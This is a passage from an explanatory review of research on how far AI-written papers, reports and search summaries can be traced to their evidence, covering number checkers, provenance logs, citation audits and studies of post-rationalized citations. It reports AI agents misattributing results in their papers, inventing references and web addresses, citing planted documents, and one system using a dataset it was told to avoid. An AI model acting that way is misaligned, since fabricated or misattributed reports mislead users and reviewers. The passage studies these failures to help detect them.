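The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys. For 0.8749, these are nearby values from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies a number only if it outscores every decoy. The 0.8749 passed because the paper called it a half-chain entropy and the log entry had almost the same label. The 0.1000 failed because the paper presented it as an encoder's result, but its best match in the files was a configuration setting.

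To validate the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They had fixed the checker's main settings beforehand, and the annotators could not see its verdicts. Two annotators independently labeled 48 of the numbers. They agreed on 94% after one of them made four corrections, prompted by an AI-assisted review against the written rules. Both annotators belonged to the research team, so labels from outsiders would be a useful check.

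Excluding 45 items that were settings or extraction errors, 158 of the numbers were traceable and 53 were not. Of the untraceable numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning they existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the checker had certified, so 53 out of 211 is not the error rate of the papers. Adjusted for the sampling, misattribution accounted for 81% of unsupported numbers.

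Some of these mistakes would be very hard to spot from the paper alone. One agent credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57 when the matching entry in its files recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. The results for three ways of checking show that searching the files for the number would find it in both cases.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
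|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the evidence the annotators saw | About 150 | 19 |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker | 78 | 7 |

The simple search caught 6% of the unsupported numbers, the language model 64% and the checker 87%. But the checker left half of the traceable numbers uncertified, often because a sentence contained several numbers or the log had vague labels. In a separate sample held back for the final test, it certified about 23% of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable. A certificate from this checker is therefore good evidence that a number came from the right place, but a person should check the numbers without one, since many of them may be traceable too.

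Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's Astra 6, though the analysis included only four of those papers. For seven of the other agents, the averages ranged from 8% to 17%. One of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, had 14% of its numbers certified, but the benchmark's judge model had rated it almost as highly as the best agents. The researchers suggest that the judge looked at a few headline figures, which were right, and missed the poor records behind the rest. Agents could avoid much of this problem by inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them, as some systems do with placeholders for data tables.

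### An article with its evidence attached

An agent can also build the links while it writes. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated web article. Six of its seven AI components search for background, write and run the analysis code, plan the story, design the graphics, build the page and review it. The last, the Inspector, links the sentences and charts to their evidence, which can be a line of code or a web address.

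Lin and colleagues compared 18 of its articles with published articles from The Economist, The Pudding and the TidyTuesday community that were based on the same data. A model from another company tried to verify each statement by running code on the data or opening the cited source. It could trace 93% of the claims in the AI articles to evidence, but only 25% of those in the human articles.

Lin and colleagues warn that these percentages measure the share of claims with a record that can be checked, not the share that are correct. They also gave the verifier the Inspector's full record for each AI article, but only the text and the original dataset for each human article, so it had to guess how the journalist had reached each result. Much of the gap therefore comes from this difference in records. A newsroom that published its code and notes might score far higher with the same articles.

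Some good journalism also involves no calculation that could be rerun. An article on repair cafés explained that manufacturers build products so that independent mechanics cannot get the parts or diagnostic tools they need. The reporter learned this from people, while the AI system could only rank which items people managed to repair. Including the explanation might make the article count as less traceable.

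Of the 53 people who rated the articles, 66% found the Inspector helpful and 25% found it distracting, mainly because the traces could be dense. These are opinions about the display, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether it helped anyone catch an error.

### Tracing an error back through several agents

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, often divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. An error can enter at any stage. If the report mentions "nest predation" without saying that the nests were artificial, the searcher may have dropped the word, or the orchestrator may have cut it from an accurate note. A reviewer can't tell which from the report alone, but can find out from a log of the text that each agent received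 and produced.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, use these logs to locate errors. They begin with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support, and compare it with the material the orchestrator received. A judge model asks four questions in order:

1. Does anything in the input fully support the sentence? If not, the agent added something of its own.
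2. Does the sentence still have support without the parts of the input that have no citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence have a citation?
4. Do its citations cover the input it relied on?

If the answer to any question is no, the method assigns the error to that agent and stops. If every answer is yes, it traces the supporting passage back to the agent that wrote it and repeats the questions there, until it finds an error or reaches the original web page. In the capercaillie example, if the searcher dropped "artificial", the orchestrator's sentence would match the researcher's note and the note would match the searcher's summary. The summary would not match the article, so the method would assign the error to the searcher.

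Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. Yet when they tested random sentences from each agent, they found errors in 70.8% of the researcher's and only 30.9% of the orchestrator's. One reason for the difference is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first failure. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore probably overstates how many errors began with the orchestrator.

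The judge model also makes mistakes. On 50 sentences that people had labeled too, it chose the same category 76% of the time. That is accurate enough for a developer to find which component needs work, but not for a reviewer to settle a single case. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information had almost the same effect. Both gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of three to four points.

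A log of this kind contains the text that passed between agents, but it does not describe the computation inside each model. Describing that computation requires a process explanation.

### Levels of traceability

Xexéo proposes a scale for how fully someone could reconstruct the production of a text. The scale is part of a larger scheme for declaring AI use, which also records how the text came about and who reviewed it. A writer can apply the scale to a whole document, a section or a paragraph. The examples here show how it might apply to a paragraph containing the 58% claim.

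| Level | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No record | The paragraph alone |
| T1 | Partial, informal notes | "Asked a chatbot about the feeding study" |
| T2 | Prompts or excerpts | The request and part of the conversation |
| T3 | Full logs, model identification and intermediate versions | The whole conversation, the model version, the article text and each draft |
| T4 | Provenance that outsiders can verify | The same files in a signed log or with a trusted third party |

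Xexéo rated the proposal itself, a product of long conversations with an AI system, as T2. Many chatbot users could reach that level by saving their conversations. Reaching T3 takes planning, because an ordinary chat transcript may not include the exact model version or the text of the pages the model read.

A high level doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can trace a particular claim. The agents in the Into the Unknown benchmark left complete working directories, which is close to T3, but their papers still attached real results to the wrong experiments. The scale also combines the amount of detail with the strength of the proof. Signed metadata is one of Xexéo's examples of T4, but a C2PA manifest could identify the tool that made a report without recording how the tool calculated 58%. An unsigned log of the calculation would be more useful for checking the claim.

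### A complete log of a wrong answer

Xexéo cautions that a traceable text with complete logs can still contain factual errors. This can happen when a source is wrong. The 2025 paper by Bamber and colleagues gives the fall in marten predation as 83%, but it should have been about 58%. Suppose a land manager asks an agent how many nests feeding would have saved at the sites that had no feeding. The agent finds in the 2024 study that martens took 170 of the 360 nests at those sites. It takes the 83% from the 2025 paper, calculates 170 × 0.83 and answers "about 141". Its log contains both papers, the passages it used, the line of code and the result, and the company signs the whole record.

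The signature is valid, and anyone who reruns the code gets 141. The number in the answer matches the right entry in the log. A trace through the agents ends at a journal article that contains the 83%, so it doesn't show an error by any of them. But the answer is far too high. Martens took 98 of the 360 nests at the fed sites, which is 72 fewer, and even the 58% reduction would give only about 99 nests saved.

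The log still makes the mistake much easier to find. A reviewer who would otherwise have no idea where 141 came from can see that it depends on just two inputs, and anyone who opens the 2024 study to check the 170 can also find the 98. Once reviewers have corrected the 83%, they can search the log for every other claim that used it.

The log would be less help if the 2024 counts were wrong, for instance because someone had recorded a badger's raid as a marten's. The reviewer could use it to trace the claim only as far as the published counts, and would need the original field records or a new experiment to find the mistake.

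## How often do cited sources support the claims attached to them?

Most people who read an AI answer have no log of how the system produced it, only links to pages that should support its claims. Researchers audit these citations by collecting answers, opening the cited pages and judging whether they support the text. Onweller and colleagues found working links to relevant pages that often lacked the specific claim. Other audits from 2025 and 2026 show the same pattern, but the rates of support vary widely. One team found support for 89% of the claims in Google's search summaries, while another found support for about half of the cited statements. The gap is largely due to the two teams measuring different things.

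### Invented addresses and references

Models without web search often invent references. William Walters and Esther Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 invented 18%. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) cite those figures and ask whether the problem persists when models can search. They tested about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and also 168,021 addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

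When an address failed to load, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They concluded that the page had existed and gone offline if the archive had a copy, and counted the address as invented if it didn't. By this test, the ten systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had pointed to real pages that later disappeared. By contrast, none of the dead links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models sometimes make up an address instead of copying one from the search results.

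Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

Invented web addresses are probably the easiest citation failure to fix, because a program can test an address without assessing the page's content. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their own answers, the share of GPT-5.1's addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors.

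In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that researchers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The test didn't measure how often cited articles support claims, so its results should not be ranked with those of the audits of support.

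A cited paper can exist but be irrelevant to the claim it is attached to. *BizSage* (2026) presents a research agent that invented none of its 894 citations, while two competing agents, InternAgent-1.5 and EvoScientist, invented five and two respectively. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields. The developers were testing their own system against rivals, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Even so, the 40% figure suggests that audits that only check whether a paper exists can miss many irrelevant citations.

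### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the Google summaries in Oumi's test, appear above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an overview for 7,583 of them. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into atomic claims and compare each claim with the text of every readable page its overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims.

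| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m.; a page gives that time for 2025 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page says 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
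| Not addressed | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS; no cited page mentions AXS |

In total, 4.1% of the claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support. The Oscars example suggests that the category for vaguer support is lenient by design, since the previous year's finishing time is weak evidence for this year's.

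Other parts of the method made Google look worse than it was. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of claims with problems would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Pages also changed before the researchers read them. In the climate category, which included many searches for the day's weather, only 48% of claims had support. An overview might have reported the temperature correctly, but the weather site had updated it by the time the crawler read the page.

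*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for medical questions. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages cited at that point.

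Only about half of the 24,060 statements (12,175) could be scored. HallOumi, a small model trained to compare statements with documents, found support for 47.1% of these. The unscored statements were factual statements with no citation (20.8% of all statements), headings or conversational text (17.8%), and statements that cited a page the researchers could not read and had no support from their other cited pages (10.9%). In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that statement gave that advice.

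HallOumi was stricter than people. On 100 statements that human coders also judged, it accepted 76.1% of those the coders considered supported and wrongly accepted 9.1% of the rest. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi accepts should be

$$0.471 = 0.761s + 0.091(1-s),$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.567. Agnoli and colleagues therefore estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the scored statements. Because the correction depends on only 100 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

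Neither percentage includes the uncited statements that readers also see. Excluding headings and conversational text, the overviews contain about 19,800 statements, cited or not, and HallOumi confirmed support for 5,735 of them (29%). Some of the others had support that HallOumi missed or that was on unreadable pages. Still, a reader who tried to check every factual statement through its own citation would often fail. Overviews for the riskiest questions were the most likely to have no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

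The difficulty of medicine doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two audits, since health was the best category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were more complex and that they used a different checker. Complexity seems to explain only a little of the gap, since the support rate measured with HallOumi rose only to 49.9% when they restricted the sample to short, single questions. The rule about which cited pages count as support for a claim is probably a larger factor. An overview cites a median of eight pages, and a claim that its own citation doesn't support may well have some support in another cited page.

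### Reliable pages and right answers

An AI answer can accurately report what its cited source says even when the source is unreliable, as Google's answers about hot-dog eating did. Xu and colleagues used ratings of news sites to score the websites that AI overviews cite, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of ordinary results. But the first three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, and people mostly click near the top.

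Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with only the top five ordinary results, using criteria for health websites such as named, qualified authors and disclosed funding. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six measures, though the differences were small. Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. The two audits are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because Google's overviews avoid much of the social media further down the page but do not improve on the top ordinary results.

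In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent, but they do not report a correlation between the two. Their results by topic suggest some connection. The five topics with the best support, which include health, politics and science, all had above-average source scores. Three of the topics with the worst support (jobs and education, technology, and shopping) had below-average scores. Searches for live information, such as school closures, explain part of that pattern, so it remains unclear whether better sources bring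 better support.

Agnoli and colleagues tested whether support predicts a good answer. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and the grades had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39.2%. In this sample, a reader could not have picked out the better medical answers by checking whether they had citations or how well those citations supported them. Gemini may have answered mostly from its training, with the citations contributing little, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test that in this audit.

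### Deep research reports

A deep research report gives the reader far more citations to check than a search summary does. Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC gave each of 14 models questions from a set of 130. A program extracted the citations and opened the cited pages. A judge model then assessed whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. A citation failed the second check if the page contradicted the facts, did not contain them or left the matter uncertain.

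| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
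| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages could therefore conclude that a report is sound when many of its citations fail. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points higher than the newer Opus 4.6. The three open-weight models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed to produce a cited report, so their rates cover only the 17% to 40% of attempts that succeeded.

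Onweller and colleagues then tested whether more searching helps. They limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions) and repeated the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
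| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's rate fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average drop of 42. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect information overload, meaning that a model with many pages in its input mixes up which page contained which fact. But a longer search may also lead a model to write more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

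The direction of the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. Onweller and colleagues do not report how many citations they checked at each depth, and the figures for two calls could come from very few, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. In the main comparison, where the commercial models averaged between 73 and 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, much better than its 16.7% at the experiment's deepest setting. The results give users no reason to assume that a longer search produces better-supported claims, but they can't be used to predict how much worse a particular report will be.

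*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar audit of answers to unsolved biomedical questions. It covers citations to papers that exist and separates full from partial support. The cited paper fully supported the claim for 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 30% of Qwen3.6's and 4% of GLM-5.1's, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations to existing papers. The judges read only each paper's title and abstract, so many claims rated as partly supported may have fuller support in the body of the paper.

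### Why the figures differ so much

Auditors can correctly report different support rates for the same answer, depending on how they measure support. For example, an answer might contain three claims, each followed by two citations. One of the two pages cited for the first claim supports it, and the same is true of the second claim. Neither page cited for the third claim supports it, but a page cited elsewhere in the answer does. An auditor who checks each claim against every cited page would report 100% support. One who checks each claim only against its own citations would report 67%. One who scores each citation separately would report 33%, since two of the six support their claims. One who counts only answers in which every claim is supported by its own citations would report 0%.

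The main audits differ in nearly all of these ways at once.

| Audit | Unit counted | Text checked | Unreadable pages | Support found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claim | All readable pages cited in the overview | Claim may count as unsupported | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Paragraph or bullet | Pages cited at that point | Left out unless another page supports the statement | 47%, or 57% corrected |
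| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence paired with one citation | That page | Citation fails the link check | 24–77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citation of a real paper | Title and abstract | Not applicable | 4–41% in full, depending on the model |

Even within one audit, the rate of problems depends on whether you count claims or whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found problems with 11% of claims, but only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. If problems occurred at random, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims, the sample average, would be free of them. The actual figure is higher because problems cluster in certain overviews.

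Confusion about units has affected the research literature. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical answers from seven models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found 50% to 90% of *responses* were not fully supported by their sources, and that even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. Xu and colleagues cite the same audit and the same range, but change the claim by giving the range as a share of *statements*. That would be a far worse result and would be hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 30%.

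Unreadable pages can raise or lower a score. Agnoli and colleagues left out 2,618 statements for which a cited page would not load and the other cited pages gave no support. HallOumi's rate would have been 56% instead of 47% if all of those unloaded pages had supported their statements, and 39% if none had. Xu and colleagues instead counted a claim as unsupported when its evidence was on a social media page they had skipped.

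Shortening a source can hide its evidence. *OpenBioRQ* and ReCite's verifier both ran this risk because they relied on abstracts. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, when they checked its topic, but they do not mention a limit for the fact check. If they applied the same limit, some citations failed only because the evidence came later on the page.

Judge models also disagree about identical evidence. In *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 classified 15.9% of the citations as not supporting their claims at all, while Claude Opus 4.7 classified 10.6% that way. GLM-5.1 was judging its own citations as well as those of the other two models. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judge models and finds that none is clearly best at deciding whether a page supports a claim. Its test set has a support rate of only 18.4%, which its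 developers kept low on purpose to make the test hard, so the rate does not describe any product's citations.

Several comparisons between these figures are therefore invalid. One audit found 89% support for Google's summaries and a later one found 47%, which does not necessarily mean that the summaries got worse between April and September 2026. The 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 57% for medical overviews do not show that deep research is more reliable than Google, since one figure counts citations and the other counts statements. Rao and colleagues mention a 2023 audit in which Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences from AI search engines. That audit covered an earlier generation of products and counted sentences rather than claims, so the difference between its 51.5% and the recent 89% does not measure progress.

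Comparisons within one audit are much safer than comparisons across audits, because the unit scored, the judge and the treatment of missing pages stay the same. Claude Opus 4.5 probably cited more accurately than GPT-5 Mini on the questions that Onweller and colleagues asked. But the models chose their own sources and wrote different numbers of claims, so one may have scored better partly by attempting less.

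### Newer models: real quotations, unreliable readings

In the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues tested systems with newer models than those in the deep research audit: GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.5 in Google's NotebookLM. Each system received the same 102 articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. For each article, it had to fill in a database row that included a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then searched the articles for the quotations.

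All 100 of Codex's quotations were genuine and on the stated page. Claude Code supplied 101 genuine quotations, with three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for 52 of the other 94. The researchers also had five systems search for articles on the topic, and every article the systems named was real. They excluded a sixth search, by NotebookLM, because it had used a dataset it was told to avoid. That search invented an article and gave it an identifier belonging to an unrelated paper.

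These are impressive results for Codex and Claude Code, but a genuine quotation does not show that the system understood the article. The researchers had a human classification of which articles discussed the plume substantially and which only mentioned it in passing. All three systems recognized the 18 substantial articles. But Codex also classified 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A reviewer who checked only the quotations would have missed these mistakes.

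The systems also summarized the whole collection. NotebookLM's summary included two direct quotations, both cited incorrectly. It attributed one to a 2024 article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. It gave the wrong page number for the other.

Another error would have passed even a perfect citation check, because several of the articles contain the same mistake. One summary described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but in the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Catching this required an expert who knew the original definition or a reader who traced the term back to the 1968 paper.

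## Does a citation show where the model got its answer?

Audits of source support compare a claim with the page cited for it. They cannot show whether the model took the claim from that page or answered from its training and then attached a document that supported the answer, which is called post-rationalization. Researchers look for post-rationalization by altering the documents a model receives or its internal computation, and some tools search its training data. Researchers disagree about whether a person checking an answer needs to know how the model arrived at it.

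### Identical answers with different causes

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and gave it to the model, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. In their Berlin example, document 1 names the capital and document 2 only praises the city's nightlife. The model could reach its answer and citation in several ways.

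| What the model did | Document cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from document 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Remembered the answer, then found a document that agreed | 1 | Supported, but post-rationalized |
| Remembered the answer, then found a document containing the word "Berlin" | 2 | Post-rationalized and unsupported |

The first two rows look identical to a reader. A citation can also be unfaithful because the document affected the answer without supporting it. For example, the model might use a document stating that Bonn is no longer the capital to arrive at "Berlin", then cite that document for the answer.

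Systems that write first and then search for sources cannot produce faithful citations in this sense, because the model did not have the document while writing. For systems that cite as they write, Wallat and colleagues propose two tests. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. They ran only the second test because they thought the first would require a better understanding of the model's internal computation.

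### A film actor in Nixon's speech

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. Wallat and colleagues gave it real users' questions, each with five short Wikipedia passages, and recorded which words in its answers carried citations. These were usually phrases of about four tokens. The researchers then copied a cited phrase onto the end of a different document and asked the question again.

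For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the words "Carl Weathers" appended. The model gave the same answer and cited documents 1, 2 and the Nixon passage.

The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of document. They discarded cases where the new answer did not repeat the original statement, because there was no longer a matching citation to compare.

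| Document that received the phrase | Cases built | Statement reappeared | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" comes from the second row, where the model cited the planted document in 273 of the 476 cases in which the statement reappeared. This was the most favorable of the three conditions, and the share would be 39% if all 702 cases were counted. The paper's abstract calls the figure a share of citations, which makes it sound as if most of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The conclusion more accurately calls it a share of "such insertions". In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations, and both may have been faithful.

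Citing a planted document could be legitimate if the document contained enough information to produce the answer. To check, the researchers took the cases where the model had cited a planted document and gave it that document alone. The model produced its original statement in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it received documents it had originally cited. Most planted documents were therefore not enough to produce the answer. But the second range is also surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers change a lot whenever its input changes.

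The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites a document because it contains the right words. It is weaker evidence that the model answered from memory, because the model could have read "Carl Weathers" in document 1 and then cited every document that contained the name.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to give one citation per sentence, so it could not cite a planted passage without dropping the original one. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

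This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets that used Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on one that used web pages. The model did not cite those passages for those claims without the planted words, so the planting caused the citations. The one-citation rule probably explains much of the difference from 57%, though the models and the scoring also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on the web pages. The study would almost certainly have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

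They acknowledge another interpretation of their main result, that some of the moved citations may reflect a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the planted words were in the passage it cited.

### Swapping parts of the computation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the decision to cite from inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Some of the work is done by attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the rest by feed-forward layers, which transform each token's numbers separately.

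Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter for a behavior. They run the model on two inputs that lead to different behavior, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the behavior changes. If it does, that suggests the parts that produced those activations matter for the behavior.

Van Dort and Heuss asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run, the model received the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it received an unrelated sentence of similar structure. The instructions were to cite a relevant document and otherwise answer from memory without a citation. After the answer, the model could either open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, *D*, and scored each patch by how much of the difference between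 the two runs it restored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. A patch that raises it from −2 to 1 restores 3 of the 6 points of difference, so it scores 0.5.

The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. The first layer added information to the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the activations at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Many later attention heads and feed-forward layers also contributed. Disrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring a single head typically recovered no more than about 30%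 of it.

Van Dort and Heuss report that the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on its decision to cite the document. It should have been central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The representation did play some part, because signals from earlier layers came together at the last token of the answer, and Van Dort and Heuss describe a correct answer token as necessary for a citation but not sufficient.

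They then adjusted the components they had found. A 20% boost to those that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. A 40% reduction in the strength of those that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. The decision to cite is therefore at least partly separate from the process that produces the answer.

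Strengthening the same components also helped on 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, but it raised the share of responses citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The instructions asked the model to judge whether a document is relevant, and matching names is a reasonable way to do that. It becomes a problem when a document mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The study covers only one small model, and larger models or models trained to cite may work differently. Most of the analysis used short questions with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they cannot say whether "Kampala" came from the document or from training.

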